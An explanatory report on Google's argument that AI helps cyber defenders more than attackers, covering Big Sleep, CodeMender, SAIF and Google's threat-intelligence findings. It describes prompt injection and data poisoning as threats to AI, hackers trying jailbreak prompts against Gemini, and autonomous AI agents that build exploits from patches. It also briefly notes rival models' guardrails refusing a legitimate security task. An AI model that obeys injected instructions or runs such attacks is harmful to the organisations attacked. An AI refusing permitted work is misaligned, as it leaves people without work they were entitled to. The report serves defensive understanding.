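# Google's argument that AI gives cybersecurity defenders the advantage

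## What does Google claim, and why would AI help defenders more than attackers?

In computer security, attackers try to break into systems and defenders try to keep them out. Attackers often start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The code or method that uses the flaw is called an exploit. Once a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but the patch protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, and defenders have little chance of stopping an attack that uses one.

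Security professionals have long thought that attackers have the advantage over defenders. Defenders have to stop every attack on every machine, while an attacker picks the target, tries as often as the budget allows and needs to succeed only once. Google calls this imbalance the Defender's Dilemma and has argued publicly since February 2024 that AI can reverse it.

The campaign began around that month's Munich Security Conference, when Venables and Hansen (2024) launched the AI Cyber Defense Initiative in *How AI can strengthen digital security*. Phil Venables was then chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, and Royal Hansen ran Google's engineering for privacy, safety and security. They promised $2 million for research grants and partnerships, a free tool called Magika that identifies file types, support for 17 security start-ups, and the extension of a $15 million training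 programme across Europe. They also counted more than $5 billion of spending on European data centres from 2019 to the end of 2024, although most of that period had passed before the initiative began.

### The argument of 2024

Google makes its full case in *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), a policy report released with the initiative. Google traces the dilemma to three causes, starting with the design of the internet. The engineers who wrote its founding protocols wanted data to get through even if parts of the network failed, and they put little weight on checking who a user is or what that user may do. Engineers have since added security to some of these protocols, but the work is very slow and can break older systems.

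Software has also grown more complex. Developers cope by adding layers that hide the complexity without removing it, and flaws arise where the layers meet. Google admits that AI will make this worse if nobody intervenes, because AI helps developers produce and run more software.

The remaining cause is a set of asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Most of the millions of organisations worth attacking have no IT staff, let alone security experts. Large companies have the staff but get more alerts than they can handle, while an attacker can concentrate on one target and wait for a mistake. An attacker who finds a zero-day can also keep it secret and use it for years. More than 40% of the zero-days that Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities, which suggests that incomplete fixes are also part of the problem.

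Google proposes to tackle complexity with models that read code and network settings at a scale no human team could manage. These models can steer developers away from unsafe choices, flag wrong settings, or help rewrite old components in memory-safe languages, which rule out a whole class of severe bugs. To tackle secrecy, it proposes that companies use AI to look for bugs as they build software, so that they find flaws before release. Organisations with no expert would get an AI one, which would start as an assistant and in some cases eventually act alone. Google imagines combining all of this into a "digital immune system" that finds flaws, writes and installs the fixes, and learns from each new attack. It conceded in 2024 that such self-healing networks did not yet exist.

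Google's claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers rests largely on the premise that anyone who attacks computers already has some skill, whereas many organisations have none. Early studies of AI in the workplace found that inexperienced workers gained the most and skilled ones only a little. So if AI makes expertise easier to get, defence should improve more than offence, because so many defenders start with none.

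This argument's weakness is that it assumes a fixed population of attackers. Someone who wants to extort money from a hospital but lacks the skill is not yet an attacker, and is the kind of novice who gains most from AI. Google acknowledges this elsewhere in the same report, where it expects AI to help threat actors with limited resources, much as the ready-made attack kits Metasploit and Cobalt Strike did. The premise therefore depends on whether novice defenders or would-be attackers are more numerous and quicker to adopt the tools. Google's best answer is that small firms should not have to adopt new tools, because AI protection should be built into the browsers, devices and cloud platforms they already use.

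In Google's early results, its Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs found by the company's sanitizers, which are tools that check a running program for errors such as reading memory it should not access. This amounted to hundreds of bugs, though Google called the rate "seemingly modest". Google's incident analysts saved 51% of their time by using generative AI and, according to the company, produced better work. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported that AI detected malicious scripts up to 70% better than traditional methods alone.

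Google took these measurements of its own tools, and they cover only defenders. A defender who works twice as fast gains no advantage if the attacker does too. The 15% figure also applies only to bugs that a conventional tool had already found, and fixing those is much easier than finding and fixing a flaw nobody has noticed.

The report makes a more cautious claim than its title page suggests. Google thinks defenders have an advantage in data, since a single security company can learn from attacks on hundreds or thousands of customers, but it calls that advantage "tenuous" and says success is "by no means assured". Some attackers will have better models than a given defender, and attackers can steal or subvert the models that defenders build.

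### What Google asked for

Each of the three verbs in the paper's title names a recommendation. "Empower" is mostly about regulation. Google asked governments to let companies keep training models on public data, to help them share security data, to exempt AI security tools from rules that let users opt out of automated decisions, and to encourage AI in critical infrastructure instead of restricting it. Google reasons that criminals ignore such rules, so the rules restrict only defenders. The trade press focused on this argument, as in Infosecurity Magazine's headline *Google Warns Unfair AI Rules Could Empower Hackers, Harming Defense*.

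The opt-out point is fair, because a user who switches off a protection can endanger everyone else on the network. The request about training data goes well beyond security, since permission to train on public data would benefit every model Google makes. A few months later, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, widened the package further in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (Walker, 2024). He was "optimistic that AI can tilt the scales" towards defenders, and listed as conditions copyright exceptions, no single AI regulator, and liability rules that hold deployers and users accountable for misuse they control.

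"Advance" is a request for research. Google complained that most publications demonstrate attacks and wanted more work on defences. It also wanted engineers to use AI while they are still designing a system, before fuzzing, a technique in which testers feed a finished program masses of odd inputs to make it crash.

"Secure" means securing the AI itself, and here Google already had a scheme to offer. It had published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). SAIF is a set of practices for anyone who builds or runs AI systems. Google designed it against four main threats: theft of a model, poisoning of its training data, extraction of confidential information from that data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips hostile instructions into the text a model reads. It has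 six elements:

1. Extend ordinary security to AI systems. Filtering inputs, for example, already protects databases from malicious commands and can help against prompt injection.
2. Monitor what goes into and comes out of AI systems, and treat attacks on them as part of the threats an organisation watches for.
3. Automate defences with AI, since attackers will probably use it to scale up.
4. Apply the same controls across all of an organisation's platforms.
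5. Test constantly, including with red teams (staff who play the attacker), and adjust the controls and the models to what the tests reveal.
6. Assess the risk of the whole business process in which the AI sits.

Most of this concerns protecting AI. Only the third element concerns using AI to protect other things, which is the subject of the Defender's Dilemma argument. A company could follow SAIF fully without making anyone's old accounting software safer. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, a policy page it still maintained in 2026, lists protecting AI and using AI to protect other things as separate priorities.

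Using AI for security and securing AI depend on each other, and more so with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent that guards a network needs access to its logs, code and perhaps passwords. If an attacker can steer that agent with instructions hidden in an email, the attacker can exploit that access. In May 2025, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) singled out rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as dangers. That October, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, which extends Google's Secure AI Framework to agents on three principles: an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe.

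Google's *Focus on Agents* turns the principles into controls. Users approve any action that changes their data or speaks for them, agents get the fewest permissions the task allows, and logs record what the agents did and why. Requiring user approval is in some tension with the fast automatic defence Google wants. In 2024 Google had already argued that the amount of human approval should depend on the action's risk.

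### The same tool in the attacker's hands

One objection is that a program able to find flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker. Google accepts this. It wrote that, without careful steering, AI could bring "yet another arms race" and prolong the dilemma far into the future. Its reply combines the premise about skill, a policy of limiting what attackers can get, and an argument about what defenders have that attackers lack.

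Venables and Snyder (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, list data first among the reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, though they call the advantage "fragile". Another reason is context, meaning knowledge of one's own systems. Venables told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive in March 2024 that a defender can tune a model on the organisation's own data to cover its whole environment, while an attacker's model has to stay generic. He added that an attacker who somehow had all that data would already have won and would not need to attack.

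This is a good argument about some kinds of attack. Defenders whose model has data on which employees normally open which databases will detect an intruder sooner, and they can use data on which servers face the internet to decide what to patch first. The argument is much weaker for flaws in widely used software, since attackers and defenders can download and search the same open-source code. With equal tools, both sides find the same flaw at about the same time, but the defender still has to write a patch, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. By 2026 Google was making a similar point. Its white paper *Combating AI-driven threats* describes AI both multiplying newly discovered vulnerabilities and helping attackers exploit them faster, leaving a gap that manual patching cannot close. On that account, the defender's advantage depends on automating repairs as well as the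 search for flaws.

Outside opinion is divided and mostly conditional. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, comes closest to supporting Google. Its *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) bases the case for defenders on their ability to delay and obstruct intruders. Defenders could, in CSET's view, gain more from AI than attackers do if AI reliably handles the tasks that overwhelm them and they keep up with faster discovery of flaws. Their success might also keep AI from attracting new attackers, a group that Google's premise about skill leaves out. But CSET calls the advantage "far from guaranteed". Solutions Review, discussing a report by Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS, describes a consensus that AI has been a net positive so far, but doubts that anyone should assume it will remain one.

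Kelly Shortridge, an engineer at the cloud company Fastly, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2023 that generative AI in security was "pretty much a solution in search of a problem". Shortridge argued that defenders could already take back the advantage by building resilient systems with modern software engineering. In March 2024, Chris Betz, then chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, thought it was too early to say which side would benefit.

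### From forecast to product

Google earns money if people accept its argument. It sells cloud computing, threat intelligence and the services of Mandiant, its security consultancy. It has also acquired the cloud-security company Wiz, for $32 billion according to OODA Loop's *Google wants AI defense to be as fast as AI offense*. Venables and Snyder linked the argument to cloud computing from the start, writing that cloud customers would benefit most because good models need data and computing on a scale that suits the cloud. That may well be true, but it also suits Google's business. The 2024 report served as marketing too. Readers could get it through Google Cloud's *Using AI to reverse the "defender's dilemma"*, a page whose form also signs them up for product news and special offers.

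Google sees more attacks than almost anyone, and its argument may still be right, but these points are a reason to follow how its wording has changed. In 2024 the claim was a forecast. Venables told Cybersecurity Dive that AI would give defenders a sizeable advantage within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. He said that security teams would first get more done, watch more systems and fix known problems faster, and that attacks and security incidents would then fall.

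On 29 January 2025 Google released a set of policy and threat papers titled *AI and security* (2025). In one of them, *AI and the future of national security*, Walker wrote that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". A year earlier Google had described defenders as outmatched. Walker's evidence for the defenders' lead was only that attackers had not yet used AI to develop novel capabilities. Venables had already suggested that attackers were slow to change because their old methods still worked. If so, their slowness is weak evidence about who will gain once both sides use AI in earnest.

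Google's language then became stronger before growing more cautious again. In July 2025, Walker (2025) hoped in *A summer of security* to "give the advantage back" to defenders. By October, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote of a "decisive advantage". Walker (2026) was more careful in *Resilience in the AI era*, claiming an advantage only for defenders who use AI.

In May 2026 Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, announced a product based on this argument. deSouza (2026), in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, says it combines Gemini, Wiz, Mandiant's intelligence and CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. In July deSouza (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, promised a "decisive defender's advantage built on deep context" and offered the bank Morgan Stanley as proof, saying it had cut the time it takes to detect threats by 99.9%, from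 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. But going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of about 97%, and a 99.9% cut would mean under three seconds, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is imprecise.

Context has remained central to Google's argument since then. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented its latest research on attackers alongside the product. In Thailand, Post Today's *แก้เกมภัยไซเบอร์ Google ชี้แนวทางใช้ AI ชิงความได้เปรียบแฮกเกอร์* (2026) reported that Google's remedy for the dilemma is to combine AI agents with an organisation's inside knowledge.

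This argument differs from the one about skill and favours a different kind of defender: a bank with a full inventory of its systems, rather than the accounting or construction firm with no security staff that Google worried about in 2024. Google Cloud's new CISO, Chris Betz (presumably the Chris Betz mentioned earlier), now thinks defenders have a significant advantage because they have the same AI capabilities as attackers and also know their own business. But Betz (2026) also reports in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that scanning Google's own code showed that a weaker model with a good expert and good supporting software beats the best model without them. If that holds generally, AI gives the least help to firms with no expert, whose gains were supposed to give defenders the advantage.

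## What have Google's AI security tools found and fixed?

Google had been building that kind of supporting software since mid-2023, when researchers at Project Zero, its team that hunts for zero-days, started Project Naptime. Glazunov and Brand (2024) published the design in June 2024. Naptime later developed into Big Sleep, the agent behind Google's best-known results.

### How Big Sleep looks for a flaw

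Naptime gives a language model the tools a human researcher would use. A code browser lets the model look up any function and every place that refers to it. The model can run Python scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to do exact calculations or build complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program on those inputs and lets the model pause it to inspect values. The model works in a loop. It reads code, guesses where a flaw may be, writes an input that should trigger it, runs the program and revises the guess.

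A model can also give a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist, so whenever it reports success, a separate controller program in Naptime checks for the expected result, usually a crash. The researchers build the target with AddressSanitizer, one of the sanitizers described above, so that memory errors show up reliably. The check weeds out false alarms, but a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, so someone still has to judge that.

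Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs that Meta wrote to measure such skills. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory errors. The researchers allowed 20 attempts per task for the new scores, but the repeated attempts explain little of the first gain. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with the tools and a single attempt, and 0.20 with 20 attempts and no tools. The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because some tasks had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with the tools and 0.32 without.

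The researchers thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would affect a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas in real software much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control.

Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, uses an AI agent that starts from a flaw that has already been fixed and looks for similar mistakes nearby, a method known as variant analysis. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that this suits language models better than an open-ended search because the agent begins with a concrete theory. The method also targets variants of earlier flaws, which make up many zero-days.

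### The SQLite flaw of 2024

The Big Sleep team chose SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, for its first large trial on real software. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with the developers' description of it. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then searched the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed.

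In the successful run, the change affected how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent guessed that SQLite might mishandle some conditions in these queries and adapted one of the developers' tests to check. The test failed because it needed a module missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent then found a substitute in the code and wrote a new query that crashed the program.

The agent had triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. SQLite normally identifies a column by a number of zero or more, but uses −1 for a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle −1 separately and used it to calculate a position in a list. The agent's copy of SQLite contained a debugging check that made the program crash when this happened. Ordinary copies have no such check, and the team found that they would write to memory just before the start of the list, which an attacker could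 probably exploit. The agent's theory was vague before the crash, but afterwards it produced an accurate explanation that was almost ready to send to the developers.

SQLite's developers and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the program for years, so the team looked into why nobody had found the flaw. OSS-Fuzz tested a version without the module that contained it. Another set-up used a copy of the function from before the mistake. A third would have covered the right code, but few people seemed to use it. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw, though it said AFL is poorly suited to database queries. So the flaw survived partly because of gaps in testing that people could have closed without AI. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep did at the time.

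Google believed its SQLite find was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The qualifiers matter because Team Atlanta had found another SQLite flaw earlier in 2024, in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. That flaw was a null-pointer dereference, which usually just crashes a program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw Google found in October 2024, on the day they heard of it. It had not reached an official release, so no users were at risk.

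### The attack Google says it prevented

In July 2025 Walker announced that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were about to use. It is listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil a real-world attempt to exploit a flaw.

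A spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of hackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed its "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Joyce (2025) adds in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that a person doing the same job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack was coming.

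Google wouldn't say who the hackers were or what the traces consisted of. It also refused to give technical details to SecurityWeek, which wrote in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* that it was unclear what information Big Sleep had received and how Google knew an attack was likely. This gap is serious because Big Sleep had much less to do if the traces already pointed to a particular part of SQLite than if they showed only that somebody had a zero-day.

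Outsiders can at least check that the flaw was real. *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the technical advisory that Google eventually published that August. According to the advisory, queries with a very large number of columns made a counter overflow and become negative, and SQLite then read and wrote memory outside the intended array.

Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. Walker called it critical. Google scored it 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high, according to the catalogue entry reproduced by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre as CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025). Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* gives the software company's rating as "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker needs fairly specific conditions. SQLite's developers consider the flaw less serious still. They describe it as a read past the end of an array, available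 only to someone who can already insert database commands into an application, and they think few real applications allow that. Google, by contrast, warns in its advisory that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code. Neither is a neutral judge, since the developers have long complained that CVE entries are exaggerated and Google had a success to announce.

Google's entry in the catalogue also gives Big Sleep more modest credit, listing Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

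Nobody outside Google can verify that an attack was planned. SecurityWeek noted that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no SQLite flaws among those it knew attackers had exploited, though the list is incomplete. In April 2026 CISA still recorded only a proof of concept for this flaw. We would expect the same records whether Google stopped an attack in time or no attack was imminent. I would therefore treat the discovery of the flaw as established, but Google's claim that it prevented an attack as unverified.

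### The record since then

Google published the first batch of vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep in August 2025. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software such as the image editor ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that Google gave all 20 the same second-level priority for fixing, though their impacts ranged from low to high. Google withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed the vulnerabilities.

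Google lists Big Sleep's disclosed findings on a public issue tracker, but its main 2026 posts about AI and security don't include a running total or the share that maintainers have fixed.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That total includes all security bugs fixed, not only those found by AI. By March 2026, outside researchers had already sent Chrome more bug reports than in all of 2025. Chrome's engineers had built a separate system, initially based on Gemini, that found a flaw more than 13 years old. The flaw could have let an attacker who had partly compromised the browser read files on the user's computer.

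Google says Big Sleep and CodeMender check new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours, and that in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, from reaching users. These may be the most valuable finds, because they came before release. The figure of 1,072 bugs is harder to interpret, since attackers with similar tools could have found some of them first.

Google has also applied AI to investigating break-ins. In July 2025 Walker announced that a model called Sec-Gemini would power new features in Timesketch, Google's open-source tool for digital forensics. The model would search logs and carry out the first stage of an investigation automatically. Walker promised a drastic cut in investigation time but gave no figure.

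### From finding to fixing

These discoveries protect people only once a maintainer writes a patch and users install it, which can take a long time. SQLite's developers released their fix for CVE-2025-6965 on 28 June 2025, but every company that builds SQLite into its own products has to ship a separate update. The flaw's catalogue entry lists Apple's operating systems as affected up to version 26, which came out that September, and Siemens later added two of its industrial products to the entry. In September 2026, a statistical forecast that CIRCL publishes alongside the entry still put the chance of someone exploiting the flaw within a month at about 73%.

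Patches can even help attackers. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, point out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. An attacker can compare the code before and after the patch to see exactly where the flaw was. Google has since reported attackers using AI to do this with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A tool that finds hundreds of flaws could therefore leave organisations that are slow to install patches worse off, at least for a while.

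Google built CodeMender to address the first half of the problem. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses a debugger, a code browser and other analysis tools to trace a flaw to its cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. In one case the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file. The agent then writes a patch and tests it. A second language model compares the old and new code to look for anything the patch might have broken, and the agent revises the patch if there is a problem. Human researchers reviewed every patch before Google sent it to a project's maintainers.

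CodeMender can also change code to prevent attackers from exploiting flaws in it. Google used it on parts of libwebp, an image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory access. Attackers had exploited a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. This seems to me the more promising use, since nobody has to find each flaw first.

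In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. This is better evidence than the 15% repair rate Google reported in 2024, because maintainers outside Google had to accept the patches. But Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches maintainers turned down, or how serious the 72 flaws were. CodeMender was also slow, contributing about three fixes a week, and human review limits its speed.

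Google opened CodeMender to cloud customers as a preview on 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, say that it now scans for flaws as well as repairing them. To rule out false alarms, it builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox the customer controls. The customer's developers still approve each patch. The trading company Robinhood says that CodeMender found critical flaws its other AI tools had missed, but Google chose that testimonial and published no count of flaws found or fixed for customers. By September, more than 650 partners had joined a restricted programme that pairs CodeMender with a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says this pairing produces verified patches in minutes, while manual fixes took weeks.

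AI Threat Defense is meant to cover the rest of the process. Wiz maps which of a customer's systems are exposed and simulates attacks on them, so the customer can start with the flaws an attacker could reach. CodeMender proposes fixes, Mandiant helps plan how to roll them out, and monitoring tools watch for attacks in the meantime. deSouza says rival model makers, by contrast, hand security teams a huge list of alerts without helping to deal with them. In July 2026, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel still listed Wiz's ability to use CodeMender for code scans as "coming soon".

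In *The 4 lessons that guided AI Threat Defense*, Betz (2026) calls developing a patch "only part of the problem" and recommends starting with the foundational code that most other software depends on. Google says that inside the company, agents patch around the clock under human review, and engineers can quickly reverse an update that causes trouble. The white paper gives no figures for how many flaws this has fixed.

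Google has gone furthest with Chrome in getting patches to users. Triage, repair, testing and release can take as little as one or two days, after which the browser downloads the update automatically. The update takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome, which may be much later. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace most of the running program without a restart. It can do this because it controls both the code and the updates. Neither Google nor SQLite's developers have that control over a factory that runs an old Siemens system.

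### Other developers' tools

Other companies have also used AI to find security flaws. The start-up AISLE found all twelve zero-days that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced in its January 2026 security release. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the company also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 catalogue numbers. These results are at least as impressive as anything Google has published about Big Sleep.

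Google has some evidence that its specialised security model finds more issues than other models. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) gave three models the same number of runs on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The security model found 55 confirmed issues, Google's ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 were issues that neither other model found. But Google ran this test itself, on its own software, and Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's newest model. In a related test on Chrome, Google left out later rival models because their safety guardrails made them refuse the task.

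Google's engineers also use models other than Gemini. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest in the original Naptime tests, and Chrome's bug-finding system now works with both open-weight and proprietary models. In his pitch for AI Threat Defense, deSouza says the reason is that no single model finds everything the others find.

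## What do Google's own reports show about attackers' use of AI?

Whether AI gives defenders the advantage also depends on how attackers use it. Google has unusual evidence of this use because some attackers use Gemini. Its hacker-tracking unit, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), has published its findings since January 2025. The first report found that AI had changed little, but the November 2026 report describes attacks that run without a human.

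### What hackers asked Gemini in 2024

For Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), GTIG studied the prompts that known government-backed groups typed into the Gemini web application. GTIG tracks these groups and their infrastructure through technical signals, which it can match to activity on Google's services. Analysts reviewed the groups' prompts with help from language models. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

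The study covered government-backed hacking groups, known as advanced persistent threats (APTs), and information operations, which try to influence online audiences through deception. GTIG found that APT groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, with Iranian groups using it most, followed by Chinese groups. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian APT use. APT42 used Gemini to research defence experts, read up on publicly known security flaws, and write and translate material for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving attackers access. Iran also accounted for three quarters of information operations' use of Gemini.

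Chinese groups used Gemini to troubleshoot and automate tasks, much as an IT administrator would, but some of those tasks involved getting deeper into targets' networks. North Korean groups used it to draft cover letters and research jobs, probably to help place clandestine IT workers in Western companies. Russian groups made limited use of Gemini, mainly for coding tasks such as converting public malware into another programming language.

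GTIG concluded that AI made these groups more productive but gave them no new capabilities, and that it was "not yet the game-changer" some people portrayed it to be. AI gave skilled hackers a helpful framework and let less skilled ones learn and build tools faster. A few hackers tried to get around Gemini's safeguards with prompts copied from the internet, and Google says they failed.

Walker relied on this finding when he wrote in the same month that defenders were still ahead, but the study is too limited to support that claim. GTIG could study only groups it already knew and could recognise on Gemini, so it would have missed a careful group using a new account. It also couldn't see what hackers typed into other companies' chatbots or into models running on their own machines, so Russian hackers may have used little AI or may have used these other models. The study also left out ordinary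 criminals, who may gain more from easy access to expertise than a government agency does.

Google was also reporting on its own product, so it had an interest in finding that the product did little harm. GTIG said its findings matched those of its industry peers, which is some reassurance, but other AI companies have the same interest.

### From productivity to working attacks

GTIG's later reports test the January finding and draw on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and GTIG's own research as well as Gemini prompts. The added sources give a fuller picture but make the reports harder to compare, because a new finding may come from a new data source rather than a change in what attackers do.

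In November 2025, Google (2025) announced that attackers had begun using AI for more than productivity gains. GTIG had found malware that calls a language model while running and can change its behaviour partway through an attack. Conventional malware follows instructions written in advance, so this was the kind of novelty GTIG had not seen ten months earlier. The report described attackers as deploying such malware in active operations, while Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote slightly more cautiously that they were "experimenting" with it.

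In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains for attackers, in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. It also covered attempts to copy AI models by collecting their answers and training another model on them. Google (2026) traced the attempts it saw to private-sector entities around the world and had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by APT groups. Copying a model is closer to corporate espionage than to an attack on a hospital, but whoever runs the copy can use it where Google can't monitor the prompts.

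The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from "nascent" uses of AI to "industrial-scale" ones. GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, and thought it might have prevented the attacker from using the exploit on a large scale. Outsiders can't verify this account, or the claim that Big Sleep stopped an attack. People could already write zero-day exploits without AI, but developing one with AI went far beyond the debugging and translation that attackers used it for in 2024.

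In September GTIG described a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from many other targets. CyberInsider dates the break-in to the second quarter of 2026. According to ITPro, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instructions for AI agents to plan, build and run the campaign in under six hours, though that may not include the time spent writing the instructions. Even so, one attacker did work that would usually need a larger group.

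### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 GTIG published the edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google announced it in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

The main evidence is a system that GTIG calls exploit_agent. It combines several AI agents, some on leading commercial models and some on models the attackers host themselves. The agents watch for security patches to widely used web software, work out each flaw from its patch, write an exploit and use it on systems whose owners haven't updated. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that GTIG's analysts believe the system carried out the first attack that AI ran from start to finish.

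GTIG found the system on an exposed server, along with stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTIG inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian. The comments are evidence about who wrote or set up the system, but they don't identify a group or a government. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

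That number matters because a system that often succeeds in breaking in by itself is more alarming than one that only tries. In *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that this was GTIG's first example of an attacker automating the whole sequence to gain unauthorised access. In May, GTIG had seen AI help find a flaw and write the exploit. The newer attack left less for a person to do, but there is little public evidence about how often such attacks succeed.

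Other cases in the November report suggest that exploit_agent isn't a one-off. GTIG saw attackers use openly available attack frameworks to target an American aerospace organisation and to scan organisations across Asia. It also reported that a group linked to China was building an automated framework, probably for espionage. In August, attackers used language models in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that run PaperCut, a print-management program. Google isn't the only source for that campaign, because PaperCut and GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet traffic, each published accounts of it.

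The report also describes criminals stealing access to paid AI services, or breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI there. Some victims faced bills of more than $100,000 for a single day. This adds to the doubts about the 2024 study, since an attacker's activity on a victim's account looks like the victim's own.

### How much faster have attacks become?

If attackers can automate the step from patch to exploit, defenders should have less time to install updates. A widely repeated statistic seems to confirm this, with the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation falling from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days in 2026.

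The figures appear to come from Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. They are not GTIG's, though Google's Heather Adkins is one of the site's signatories. For each flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, the site takes the date of its entry in the public CVE catalogue and counts the days to the first recorded sign of exploitation. It then groups the flaws by the year in their catalogue number. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives these results as of May 2026, with the highest and lowest 5% of delays removed before averaging:

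| Year in catalogue number | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Average delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The 1.3 years in the statistic is the 2020 average of 487 days. The figure for 2026 was 1.6 days in March and 2.4 days in May. StackHawk, a security company, puts it at minus 23 hours, which would mean that exploitation typically comes before disclosure.

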